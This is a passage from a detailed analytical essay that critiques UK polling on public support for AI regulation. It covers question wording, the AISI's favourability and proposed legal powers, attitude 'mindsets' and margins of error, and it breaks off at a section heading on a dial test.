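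This statement also doesn't specify whether a regulator, an outside auditor or the company itself would judge the proof. It used the agree-or-disagree format, which Stone criticises elsewhere for encouraging people to agree. The result is reasonable evidence that people want caution, but it can't show that the forced choice correctly measured support for government powers.

### The rise from 62% to 72%

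The other survey Stone cites is the joint series by the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes. Stone calls it a "longitudinal tracker", reads the change from 62% to 72% as growing support for regulation, and treats Diffusion's own 85% as the latest figure in that trend.

The first two figures come from a question about what would make people more comfortable with AI, which allowed multiple answers. In the second survey 72% ticked laws and regulations, 65% ticked procedures for appealing against an AI's decision, and 61% ticked information about how a system had reached its decision. Some people might have thought laws sensible but left them unticked because they already felt comfortable with AI. Others might have favoured a very strict regulator but left laws unticked because they thought no law could make AI acceptable. People who did tick laws could have been thinking of data protection law,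 which already exists.

The looser reading began with the survey series itself. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the report on the first survey, said that most people in Britain "support regulation of AI" and cited the comfort question as evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) described the result accurately in its title but also mentioned "a growing desire for regulation", which goes beyond what people had said.

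The institutes are more careful than Stone about the rise. They questioned different people each time, so they call their surveys cross-sectional rather than longitudinal and warn that comparisons between the two surveys are "not conclusive evidence of changes over time". Questioning different people, as election pollsters do every week, is not a serious flaw in itself, because it can show that the public as a whole has changed, though not which individuals have changed their minds.

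Changes in the survey are a better reason for caution. In *How do people feel about AI?*, which presents the two datasets, Modhvadia notes that the first sample covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom. This difference cannot explain much, because Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK's population. Even if everyone there had ticked the box, the total would have risen by little more than one percentage point.

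The questions surrounding the comfort item changed more. The first survey covered 17 uses of AI, and the second covered eight, including mental health chatbots and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The second also included questions on experiences of online harms such as deepfakes and fraud. Thinking about a mental health chatbot may make a person keener on laws than thinking about a targeted advert would. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could have been small.

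Other figures suggest that at least part of the rise was real. A ten-point change is much too large to be due to chance in samples of several thousand. Concern also rose for every use of AI that appeared in both surveys, including from 44% to 59% for systems that assess welfare claims. But the share who wanted a way to appeal also rose, from 59% to 65%. People may have ticked more boxes in general because they were more worried about AI, in which case the extra demand was for several kinds of reassurance and only partly for laws.

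Diffusion's 85% does not belong on the same trend line because it came from a forced choice between strong laws and trusting companies. Nobody put that choice to the British public in 2023, when it might also have produced 85%. The institutes' two surveys suggest that more people came to see laws as reassuring between 2022/23 and 2024/25, but they cannot show whether support for a regulator has grown since. Only repeating the same question would show that.

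### When the wording points the other way

Organisations that want less regulation can find majorities too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, published a poll of UK residents in July 2024. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports that 56% believed policymakers should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Like many questions on the other side, this one is weak because it gives respondents a reason to agree, and few people want unintended consequences.

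In the same poll, 76% wanted clear labels on AI-generated content immediately, and 70% wanted AI companies to be legally accountable for negative outcomes. If the same people answered every question, at least 32% must have wanted both caution about new laws and immediate labelling. A person can consistently want a particular rule now and worry that Parliament will write a bad one. But a lobbyist could accurately quote only the 56%, and a campaigner only the 70%, leaving out the rest of the poll.

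Stone's survey tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. All were asked how important it was for the UK government to be "creating strong laws to regulate AI", but some versions added an ending about not relying on American technology or about acting before China does. Stone reports that the American ending raised the national result by ten points and the Chinese one by two. The proposed laws were the same in each version, yet the American ending moved the answers by as much as the whole rise in the institutes' comfort question.

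In the version of the importance question without an ending, the group most worried about AI surprisingly gave a lower score than the group most relaxed about it. The worried group, which Stone calls Alarmed Populists, had a net score of +41, compared with +80 for the relaxed group, the Market Optimists. Yet Alarmed Populists had chosen strong laws over trusting companies by 96% to 3%, and Market Optimists by only 69% to 24%. Only about a third of each group saw this version, perhaps 150 to 180 people, but a gap of 39 points is too big to put down to chance.

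The chart may be wrong, or the wording may explain the discrepancy. The importance question referred to laws made by the UK government, while the forced choice referred only to laws that "we need". Alarmed Populists have almost no trust in the government's ability to control AI, and some may have doubted that its laws would do any good. If so, naming the government in a question could make the people who most want AI under control look like the least interested in regulating it.

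## Who people want to hold the powers

People may want the state to control AI even if they doubt that it can. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the main report of the UK AI Compass, found that in late 2025, 80% of UK adults distrusted the government's ability to control AI. On this question, 48% trusted the government "not at all", 31% trusted it "not too much", and only 18% had any trust in it.

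In the same survey, 78% preferred giving the government powers over risky AI to trusting the companies. Given the size of the two majorities, at least 58% of respondents must have held both views.

People can distrust government and still want it to regulate AI, because the alternative was the companies, which they trust even less. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that 9% of people in ControlAI's January 2025 poll trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. In the first survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in 2022/23, 66% of people were worried about private companies building AI to assess welfare claims, and 51% were worried about a government body doing so. A policy researcher in one of Diffusion's focus groups gave another reason why distrust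 needn't weaken the demand for rules: "the only entity that can make rules is government", so people have to insist that it become capable of making them.

### Why people distrust the government on AI

An independent regulator would do more to reassure people who think ministers are too close to the industry than to reassure those who think the state is incompetent. If people simply dislike the government of the day, a new prime minister might reassure them more than a new regulator would. None of the surveys covered people's reasons, so the evidence is indirect.

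The best evidence on industry influence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll. According to CIR Magazine, 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI. However, respondents were told of this danger and asked whether it worried them, so somebody who had never thought about lobbying could easily say yes.

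There are real cases behind the worry. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a role at Anthropic that the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called a global lobbying role, and he planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". The case came too late to have influenced either survey, but respondents may have had similar cases in mind.

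Doubts about competence are harder to measure. Diffusion mostly blames industry influence, although its question was about the government's *ability* to control AI. Some focus-group participants directly questioned the state's competence. An NHS data analyst in Leeds worried that the people who sign the health service's technology contracts "don't always understand the technology". Other respondents may have thought that no British government, however able, could control products made in California, or that nobody can control AI.

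General distrust of government is probably the main reason people distrust it on AI. Diffusion cites an Ada Lovelace Institute figure of 59% for distrust of government overall. If that figure were comparable with the one for AI, general distrust would account for roughly three-quarters of the distrust on AI, leaving about 21 points for industry influence, incompetence and everything else. The figures come from different surveys with different questions, so this split is only a rough guide.

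The level of trust also depends on the question's wording and timing. In January 2025 the polling firm Survation asked 1,072 British adults whether they trusted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to ensure that AI benefited society as a whole. The Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) reports that 55% did not and 35% did, so trust was about twice as high as in Diffusion's survey eleven months later. Starmer's standing fell between the two surveys, but people may also find it easier to trust a politician to spread the benefits of AI than to trust a government to control it. Diffusion's 80% figure also refers to Starmer's government, which Andy Burnham's replaced in July 2026.

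Distrust did not usually mean that people had given up. Diffusion sorted its 48 focus-group participants by whether they believed institutions could still act on AI. Thirteen thought action was possible and worth demanding, nine thought it would never come, and 26 expressed both views at different times. One researcher made these judgements. Diffusion also held no separate focus group for the Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest of its six attitude groups, who might well have been more resigned.

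### How people rate regulators, AISI and the companies

Diffusion also asked how favourably people viewed a list of institutions and public figures. Independent regulators had a net score of +26, the highest of any institution. AISI scored -8, "AI technology companies" -24 and "US AI technology companies" -33.

The word "US" therefore lowered the companies' net rating by nine points. Their favourable share fell by five points, so their unfavourable share must have risen by about four. Diffusion describes the comparison in one place as a side-by-side rating of the two labels and in another as an A/B test, which usually means that different people see each version. If the same people saw both labels, some may have rated the American companies lower because the list drew attention to the contrast. Either way, the result is awkward for a voluntary system, which depends on the public trusting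 mostly American companies to keep their word.

More than half of respondents (54%) expressed no opinion of AISI, the highest rate for any institution on the list. Its net favourability of -8 therefore implies that only about 27% viewed it unfavourably and 19% favourably.

AISI's score is low more because few people view it favourably than because many view it unfavourably. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% had no opinion of independent regulators. Their score of +26 would then mean that 53% were favourable and 27% unfavourable, the same unfavourable share as AISI's. The entire 34-point gap would come from people who liked regulators but had no opinion of AISI.

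Even the 27% may have been reacting to the words "AI" and "Security" in AISI's name rather than judging its work, since few people outside government and the industry have any contact with it. Its score falls between those of regulators and AI companies, as one might expect for an unfamiliar body with "AI" in its name.

The comparison is also unfair to AISI because respondents asked about "independent regulators" could think of whichever regulator they liked, or of none in particular. Real regulators can become very unpopular. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, was independent and had statutory powers, yet in July 2025 ministers announced that they would abolish it after years of public anger over sewage and bills. A new AI regulator might begin with some of the goodwill people feel towards independent regulators in general, but it could lose that goodwill. It would also be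 unknown at first, and whoever ran it probably would be too. Nobody in Diffusion's five focus groups could name a person they trusted on AI.

Diffusion concludes that the public has a "strong preference" for an independent regulator over AISI in its present form, and wants AISI to become an independent body with legal powers. The ratings don't establish either claim, because respondents rated the two bodies separately and nobody asked them to choose between the two or told them what powers AISI lacked. It is much safer to conclude only that a body people recognise as an independent regulator would start with an advantage.

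### The 74% who would make AISI a regulator

In ControlAI's January 2025 poll, 74% supported making AISI a regulator, which seems to contradict the -8 result. YouGov collected the answers for both surveys, so the gap cannot be due to using different polling firms.

The question has two published descriptions. ControlAI summarises it as "empowering" the institute "as a regulator", and presents this as a way of halting the rapid development of superintelligence. Perrigo describes it as support for a pledge Labour made before the 2024 election, to enshrine the institute in law and give it power to act as a regulator. Both could describe the same question, but if respondents had read them, the two descriptions would have affected them differently. Mentioning superintelligence might frighten people into agreeing, while mentioning Labour's pledge might appeal to those who think parties should keep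 their promises and put off those who dislike Labour.

Both descriptions told respondents that a body with "AI Safety" in its name would gain the power to regulate. Most approved of it having that role, which they could do without having heard of the body before. Diffusion's respondents were given only the name, which by then had changed from "Safety" to "Security". The new name may sound less like protection for ordinary people and more like a matter for the intelligence services.

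The two results are therefore compatible. If one group of people had given both sets of answers, at least 28% would have supported making AISI a regulator while having no opinion of it. Some of the 27% who viewed it unfavourably might also have supported the change, because people who think AISI is weak may want it to have more power.

Polls have also found majority support for other bodies that did not yet exist. In a Public First poll of 2,000 UK adults in March 2023, cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, 62% supported a new government agency, similar to the medicines regulator, to regulate new AI models. In October 2023, 78% supported a global watchdog, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*. The 74% is good evidence that people want somebody to do the job, but weaker evidence that they want AISI to do it, because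 ControlAI's summary reports no similar question about a new body or an existing regulator.

### An independent regulator or the government

The joint surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes came closer to making people choose. The first covered just over 4,000 adults in Great Britain in 2022/23, before AISI existed. Respondents could pick up to two of seven actors as "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely". An independent regulator was picked by 41%, and no other actor, including the government and the companies developing the technology, got more than 26%. The order was much the same whether or not people felt well informed about new technologies.

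Unlike Diffusion's forced choice, this question separates an independent regulator from the government, and the regulator led by at least 15 points. The 41% may understate support for independent oversight, because respondents could pick only two options and four were independent of ministers and companies: the regulator, an oversight committee with citizen involvement, international standards bodies and university researchers. However, the question did not mention any powers, so "most responsible" could mean anything from publishing advice to switching systems off.

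In the second survey, in autumn 2024, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator, according to NatCen. That would be a rise of 17 points in two years, well above the ten-point rise on the comfort question.

It is unclear whether the second survey kept the first survey's limit of two choices. In the first survey the seven shares added up to 171%, so people made about 1.7 choices on average, and many must have used both. If the second survey allowed three or four, some people who had previously left out the regulator could have added it without changing their minds. Unless the limit was the same, the move from 41% to 58% does not show that support grew. The second survey still found that most people (58%) thought an independent regulator should be responsible.

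People do not always insist on independence, though. NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, uses another question from the 2024 survey, about what would make people more comfortable with AI. Between 54% and 58% of people in each political group that NatCen compared chose approval by a "government regulator". The word "government" did not put most people off, even at a time when most of them distrusted the government. Many may not distinguish much between a regulator that ministers control and one that they don't, since the Food Standards Agency and Ofcom are both "the government" in ordinary speech.

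Most people seem to want a public body with authority over AI companies. When given the choice, more of them choose an independent body than choose the government itself. Parliament cannot infer from this whether the independent body should be AISI.

### Whether legal powers would help or harm AISI

People who admire AISI's work disagree about whether legal powers would protect its voluntary access to new models or endanger it.

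The argument for legal powers is that the voluntary arrangement keeps failing. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was worried in 2024 by reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked the leading laboratories in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

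A British law would probably have helped more in the first case than in the second. If a company is just reluctant, a legal duty backed by a large fine gives it a strong reason to comply. If its own government objects, the company has to disappoint either the British or the American government, and it may decide to launch late in Britain or not at all. British customers would then go without the model, and AISI would still not have tested it. But the White House made a request, and a legal duty could have made it easier to refuse for a company that wanted to keep working with AISI.

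The main argument against giving AISI enforcement powers is the Tony Blair Institute's reasonable worry that companies would be less candid with it. A law can force a company to hand over a model but cannot make its engineers explain where the safeguards are weak, and a developer facing a possible ban would want its lawyers to check every answer. Enforcement would also take up the time of AISI's technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its most critical asset and warn against overstretching.

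Their own proposals would make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to support British firms that check AI systems, partly by developing Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. They also want it to do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. This would give AISI useful work if the laboratories denied it early access. But nobody in Britain would have the right to see a dangerous model before its release, the power many supporters of a regulator want most.

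*Guardrails for growth*, which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, tries to keep the benefits of both approaches. It says that Britain must protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation that AISI's work depends on, but that this cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their use. The committee would have the government, answerable to Parliament, decide which risks are acceptable. An independent regulator could enforce limits set by ministers under that system, but it would have less freedom than some campaigners imagine.

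Much of the disagreement disappears if one body has the power to inspect a model and another has the power to punish its developer. British aviation already works roughly like this. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash, but it works to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. AISI could similarly have a legal right to test models, while a separate regulator decided how to act on the results. Labour's early plans went part of the way. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that the planned AI bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers. Separation would let AISI's scientists work with developers without having to fine them. It would not remove the problem entirely, because companies would know that the regulator could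 read AISI's findings.

No British poll appears to have put this choice to the public. Neither description of ControlAI's question mentions that AISI might lose access or candour by becoming a regulator, and Diffusion's forced choice did not mention AISI. A pollster would first have to explain what AISI does and why companies currently give it access, and that explanation could easily determine how people answer. They might prefer to leave AISI alone if they read that the companies cooperate willingly, but want to give it legal powers immediately if they read about the 17 days in September.

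## How attitude groups, ages and party supporters differ

A group may reject AI regulation altogether even when a large national majority supports it. Stone sorted survey respondents by their attitudes to AI instead of their age, class or party, and called the six resulting groups "mindsets". The table gives each group's estimated share of UK adults and three of its main characteristics.

| Mindset | Share of adults | Have used an AI tool | Concerned about AI's future | Trust the government to control AI |
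|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% | 27% | 41% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% | 46% | 38% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% | 81% | 10% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 44% | 62% | 17% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 52% | 97% | 3% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 31% | 83% | 10% |

Market Optimists are two-thirds male and the only group in which most people are excited about AI. Hopeful Regulators are split almost evenly between excitement and concern. Pragmatic Sceptics are the most middle-class group, and three-quarters of them think AI is developing too fast. Alarmed Populists are more often women, and hardly any of them are excited. Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists are 55 or older. About a quarter of the Uncertain Middle couldn't say whether they were excited or concerned.

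### How Stone built the groups

Stone used latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes the public contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. The method estimates the patterns and group sizes that best fit the survey answers, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Researchers usually assign people to their most likely group. Someone who worries about AI, thinks it is moving too fast and expects the rich to gain most from it would probably be placed in the Alarmed Populists.

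Stone chose the number of groups by comparing versions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra groups, and by considering how easy the groups were to interpret. An earlier study in California had a single "Disengaged" group, which Stone split in two for Britain. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen five groups instead of six. The six groups are a useful summary of the survey, but people near a boundary may have more in common with those just across it than with the rest of their own group.

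The groups were defined by concern, excitement, trust, the perceived pace of AI and beliefs about who will gain from it. It is therefore unsurprising that 97% of Alarmed Populists are concerned, and their views on regulation are more informative.

### Support for strong laws in each group

The next table shows the groups' net ratings of independent regulators and AISI, and how they answered Stone's forced choice between strong laws and trusting AI companies.

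| Mindset | Strong laws | Trust companies | Net rating of independent regulators | Net rating of AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 96% | 3% | +13 | −33 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 94% | 4% | +44 | −2 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 90% | 5% | +21 | −23 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 74% | 20% | +34 | +18 |
| Uncertain Middle | 73% | 10% | +7 | −22 |
| Market Optimists | 69% | 24% | +37 | +27 |

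All the attitude groups favour strong laws, but the lead ranges from 93 points among Alarmed Populists to 45 among Market Optimists, so Stone overstates the agreement by calling it a "uniform demand" for strong regulation. Even Market Optimists prefer strong laws by nearly three to one. Opposition is concentrated among Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators, who make up 29% of the public but nearly two-thirds of the people who would rather trust the companies.

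Stone's respondents disagreed about sharing anonymised NHS records. Market Optimists were in favour by 71% to 24%, while Alarmed Populists were against by 69% to 23%. The two groups' agreement on strong laws is more notable because they can disagree this sharply.

Stone did not publish the groups' answers to the survey question closest to the proposed regulator, which asked about powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. Stone writes that even Market Optimists overwhelmingly support stronger "government powers", but the accompanying chart is about laws. Still, the national result makes it very unlikely that most Market Optimists opposed the powers. Only 10% of the public preferred to trust the companies on that question. Market Optimists are a sixth of the public, so if most of them had chosen that answer, they would have accounted for more than eight of those ten percentage points.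 On strong laws, where the national minority was also 10%, they accounted for about four.

Stone's chart on the importance of strong laws, in which Alarmed Populists scored lower than Market Optimists, is probably mislabelled. Elsewhere Stone reports almost exactly the same percentages for a question about whether Britain should develop its own AI, and the endings about America and China fit that question better. The low score is therefore poor evidence that Alarmed Populists care less about regulation. The ten-point rise from mentioning America was probably also in support for building British AI.

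The name "Hopeful Regulators" is also misleading. Stone describes this group as strongly in favour of regulation, but one in five of its members would trust the companies, a higher share than in any other group except the Market Optimists. Most Hopeful Regulators don't trust the government to control AI, though they are about twice as likely to do so as the public overall.

AISI's national score of −8 averages positive ratings from two groups, clearly negative ratings from three and an almost neutral rating from one. The two groups that like it also have the most people who would trust the companies. If ministers made AISI the regulator, it would start with goodwill from people who are relaxed about AI but would have to win over those who most want AI controlled. A new independent body would have an easier start, especially among Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics, who both rate independent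 regulators 46 points higher than AISI. Even so, Alarmed Populists rate independent regulators at only +13, although nearly all of them want strong laws.

### How precise the group figures are

Small groups have large sampling errors. In a simple random sample, the margin of error in percentage points around a result of 50% is 98 divided by the square root of the sample size. For the 2,774 people in Stone's weighted sample, it is 1.9 points.

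Stone states a margin of error of 2.7 points, about 1.45 times that of a random sample of the same size. The survey included extra Black and Asian adults and extra voters in marginal seats, and Stone then gave their answers less weight so that they did not distort the national figures. Uneven weights make a sample less precise, so the 2,774 people surveyed provide about as much precision as 1,300 chosen at random.

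The smallest group, the Uncertain Middle, contains about 308 people. The simple formula gives a margin of 5.6 points, and multiplying by 1.45 to account for weighting raises it to about 8. This assumes that weighting reduces precision equally in every group, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The same calculation gives a margin of between 5 and 6 points for the largest group, the Disengaged Traditionalists. Margins are smaller for results near 100%, so the 94% among Pragmatic Sceptics has a margin of about 3 points.

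The margin of error on a gap between two groups reflects the error in both groups' figures. The five-point gap on strong laws between Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators has a margin of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 20-point gap between Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Sceptics has a margin of about 7 points and is almost certainly real. The data therefore support a division into three groups with support at or above 90% and three with support of around 70%, but they cannot show which of the bottom three supports strong laws most.

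These margins leave out some of the uncertainty. The calculation treats YouGov's respondents as a random sample, although they volunteered for its panel. It also treats each person's attitude group as known, when the statistical method can only estimate it.

### Whether familiarity reduces the demand for rules

Many promoters of new technology assume that people fear it because they do not understand it. If that is true, worry about AI should fade as people use it, and demand for rules might fade too.

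Stone concludes that knowing about AI does not make people less worried and "may actually make them more so", based largely on a comparison of the three groups that use AI most. Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Sceptics are almost equally likely to have used an AI tool (83% and 82%), but 81% of Pragmatic Sceptics are concerned, compared with 46% of Hopeful Regulators. Pragmatic Sceptics are also more likely to support strong laws, by 94% to 74%.

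This comparison can't show how using AI changes people's attitudes, because Stone used concern to define the groups. The Pragmatic Sceptics do show that many people use AI and still want it controlled.

Comparing all six groups gives some support to the view that Stone rejects. Support for strong laws averages about 79%, still a large majority, in the three groups where more than 80% have used AI, and about 89% in the other three. The pattern is loose, since the Uncertain Middle uses AI fairly little and is not especially keen on strong laws.

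Stone also relies on an "AI Literacy Index", which, according to the methodology, averages nine questions about how familiar people feel with AI's risks, concepts and technologies. Nobody tested what they knew. Hopeful Regulators score highest, followed by Pragmatic Sceptics, but someone who has read many inaccurate articles about AI could also score well. The index therefore cannot establish Stone's claim that many people are scared because they understand AI.

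Better evidence comes from the second survey by the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes, in autumn 2024. In the British Social Attitudes report *BSA 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. They allowed for age, income, education, ethnicity and political outlook. People with basic digital skills had odds of choosing laws about 1.7 times those of people without such skills. For example, if 60% of people without the skills chose laws, about 72% of otherwise similar people with them would do so.

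The digitally skilled were also more positive about most uses of AI, including robotic care assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT. People more familiar with technology were therefore less worried about AI but more interested in laws. However, digital skills are not the same as experience of AI, and skilled people may simply have ticked more boxes in an online survey. The question also asked what would reassure people, and those with good digital skills might find a new law more reassuring because they can imagine how it would work.

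The change over time is also weak evidence that using AI does not greatly reduce people's interest in laws. The institutes began their first survey in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. By the second survey, 40% of adults had used a large language model (the technology behind such chatbots), according to NatCen. The share choosing laws rose by ten points between the surveys, though other things also changed in that time.

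Using AI probably makes people somewhat less anxious and may make a few of them more willing to trust AI companies. There is little sign that it would end majority support for regulation, and even supporters of faster adoption don't seem to expect that. When announcing the Tony Blair Institute's research, Margetts and Mökander described the public as wanting reassurance that AI is safe and works in their interests.

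### Whether mindsets predict better than demographics

Stone claims that the mindsets predict people's policy views more reliably than any single demographic characteristic. Support for strong laws does vary more between mindsets, from 69% to 96%, than between ethnic minority and White British respondents, who differ by seven points.

Some of this advantage is built in, because Stone sorted people partly by whether they think AI is dangerous and moving too fast, and people who think so will usually want laws to control it. The groups may therefore predict opinion accurately without explaining much about why people differ. The question about NHS records is a fairer test, because it concerns privacy and medical research more than the general danger of AI. The groups differed greatly on that too, so they capture something beyond the questions used to build them.

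The mindsets also have an advantage over "any single demographic" because Stone combined several attitudes to make them. It would be fairer to compare them with several demographic facts combined. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, the website version of the research, says that age, income and location don't tell you much about what someone thinks of AI. But the same page gives a net score for excitement over concern of −7 among men under 50 with degrees, and −79 among women over 50 without them. Age, sex and education together therefore separate the public by 72 points. The mindsets, which were designed to separate the public, do so by 129 points on the same measure.

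Stone could settle the matter by publishing a model that predicts support for the investigate, audit and halt powers from age, sex, education, income and past vote together, then showing how much the mindsets add. Testing the model on new respondents would be better still. Until then, it is reasonable to think that mindsets describe opinion more sharply than demographics do, but not to dismiss demographics. Demographics are also more practical for some purposes, because a campaign can find women over 50 on a mailing list but would have to survey people to find the Alarmed Populists.

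### Age, income and ethnicity

Concern about AI is lowest among people aged 35 to 44 (58%) and highest among those aged 55 and over (78%). Sippy and colleagues also found that, after allowing for other differences, the odds of choosing laws were about 1.5 times as high among the over-55s as among adults under 35.

Younger adults may differ from older ones on who should be responsible for AI safety. In the first survey by the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes, in 2022/23, 43% of people aged 18 to 24 said that the companies developing AI should be responsible for ensuring its safe use, compared with 17% of over-55s. Respondents could choose two options, so those who chose companies did not necessarily oppose a regulator. But the result suggests that some young adults see safety mainly as the developers' job, and the industry might find them easier to persuade than their parents.

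People on low incomes were more worried about every use of AI in the survey, yet they were less likely to say that laws would make them comfortable. The odds of saying so were about 1.7 times as high among people with a household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size. Poorer respondents may doubt that new laws would be enforced for people like them. If so, the most worried people could be the hardest to reassure with new laws, even if they think laws are necessary. Sippy and colleagues did not test that explanation, and poorer respondents may also have ticked fewer boxes in general.

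In Stone's survey, 79% of ethnic minority respondents wanted strong regulation, compared with 86% of White British respondents. Minority respondents were more likely to have used AI (80% to 57%) and to trust the government with it (31% to 16%). The web edition, *UK Compass*, describes them as more favourable to AI and more "pro-government", but "pro-government" here does not mean wanting more regulation.

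The seven-point gap is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce, given roughly 500 Black and Asian adults in the extra samples. Age may explain some of it, since Britain's ethnic minority population is younger on average. After allowing for age, income and the other factors, Sippy and colleagues found that Black or Asian respondents were not significantly more or less likely than others to choose laws. They asked a different question, so their finding does not disprove Stone's result, but it is a reason to give that result little weight.

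Opinion differs more by ethnicity on particular uses of AI. In the 2024 survey, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public overall. The human rights committee's proposed regulator would probably address that concern, but a regulator that dealt only with the most advanced models would not.

### Political outlook and party

Sippy and colleagues ranked people in Britain by their answers to standard questions on economic issues and compared the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third. Laws would make 76% of the left-wing group more comfortable with AI, and 70% of the right-wing group. The difference is small, but it remained statistically significant after allowing for other factors. The researchers had expected Britain to resemble America, where research they cite found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky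 but oppose regulating it, but they mostly didn't find that pattern.

The gap was wider on the other political scale, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian. Laws would reassure 77% of the most libertarian third and 67% of the most authoritarian third. This scale, from British Social Attitudes, measures views on matters such as criminal sentencing, censorship and respect for authority, so a "libertarian" in this sense is a social liberal and may be happy to regulate business.

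The survey's wording, which offered laws that "prohibit certain uses" of AI, may have put off some authoritarians. They were much keener than libertarians on police facial recognition and on using AI to assess welfare claims, and may have worried that the law would ban uses they liked. The other option, approval by a government regulator, did not mention bans, and the difference between authoritarians and libertarians on it disappeared once Sippy and colleagues allowed for age, income and other factors. Even so, most authoritarians (67%) chose laws, more than chose approval by a regulator (54%).

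Sippy and colleagues conclude that digital skills and income matter more than political outlook. This is broadly right, but politics is not negligible. The comparison depends on how far apart people are politically, because the study treats basic digital skills as something a person has or lacks but measures political outlook on a five-point scale. On their figures, moving about two and a half points towards the authoritarian end reduces the odds of choosing laws by as much as having digital skills raises them, though few people are that far apart.

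Stone did not publish support for strong laws by party, but the mindsets allow a rough estimate because their members lean towards different parties. Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, was supported by 40% of Disengaged Traditionalists, 34% of the Uncertain Middle and 25% of Alarmed Populists. If the Reform supporters in each of those groups were typical of the group, about 88% of them would want strong laws. The same calculation for Green supporters among the Pragmatic Sceptics and Alarmed Populists gives about 95%. Reform supporters may well be less keen on regulation than others in the same mindset, but they would have to differ greatly for a majority of them to oppose it.

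Party supporters differ more in how they feel about AI. Among people who voted Labour in 2024, 58% of those who still backed the party were concerned about AI, compared with 74% of those who had switched to Reform and 79% of those who had switched to the Greens. Stone argues that trust in the state decides whether worried voters choose the Greens or Reform, with the more trusting choosing the Greens.

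The mindsets don't support this explanation very well. Pragmatic Sceptics lean strongly towards the Greens and Disengaged Traditionalists towards Reform, yet exactly 10% of each group trusts the government to control AI, though Stone's diagram labels one group "moderate trust" and the other "low trust". Disengaged Traditionalists are somewhat more likely to have no trust at all (54% to 46%), but that is a small gap to explain opposite votes. Alarmed Populists trust the government least and split almost evenly between the two parties. Age and education probably explain more. Disengaged Traditionalists are much older than Pragmatic Sceptics and less likely to be middle-class, and such differences divide Reform and Green voters on many subjects besides AI.

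There is also little sign that voters in marginal seats want something different. Stone reports that they were three points more in favour of government oversight than voters in safe seats. But the extra sample included about 400 marginal-seat voters, which gives a margin of error of around seven points, so a candidate in one of those seats has no good reason to think that local voters differ from the rest of the country on this question.

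## How listeners responded to the case for a regulator

Alarmed Populists and Market Optimists, the most worried and most relaxed of Stone's attitude groups, disagree sharply about AI companies and NHS data. But when they listened to a recorded argument for giving a regulator legal powers over AI, their ratings ended within two points of each other on a 100-point scale. Stone takes this as a sign of "a broad appetite for institutional solutions". The listeners did like the message, but the near-agreement disappeared when they judged it as a whole.

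The recording was one of five that Stone tested in the December 2025 survey, each making the case for a different approach to AI policy in under a minute. Everyone heard all five in random order. As they listened, respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found the message at that moment. Researchers call this a dial test, and campaigns use it to find out which lines of a speech work. The slider started at 50, which Stone treats as neutral, and people had to move it at least once every two seconds. After listening, they also gave each message a considered score, a single overall rating out of 100.

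A dial test shows roughly when people warm to a message, but it can't show which word they were reacting to. Listeners take a moment to react, and Stone smoothed the results, which spreads each reaction over the neighbouring seconds. Small movements mean little, because even someone whose opinion hadn't changed had to keep moving the slider.

It is also unclear what the slider measured. Stone describes it as a scale of persuasiveness but treats scores above 50 as support and scores below 50 as opposition. A listener might move the slider down because the argument was weak or because the speaker was describing something unpleasant.

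### What listeners heard

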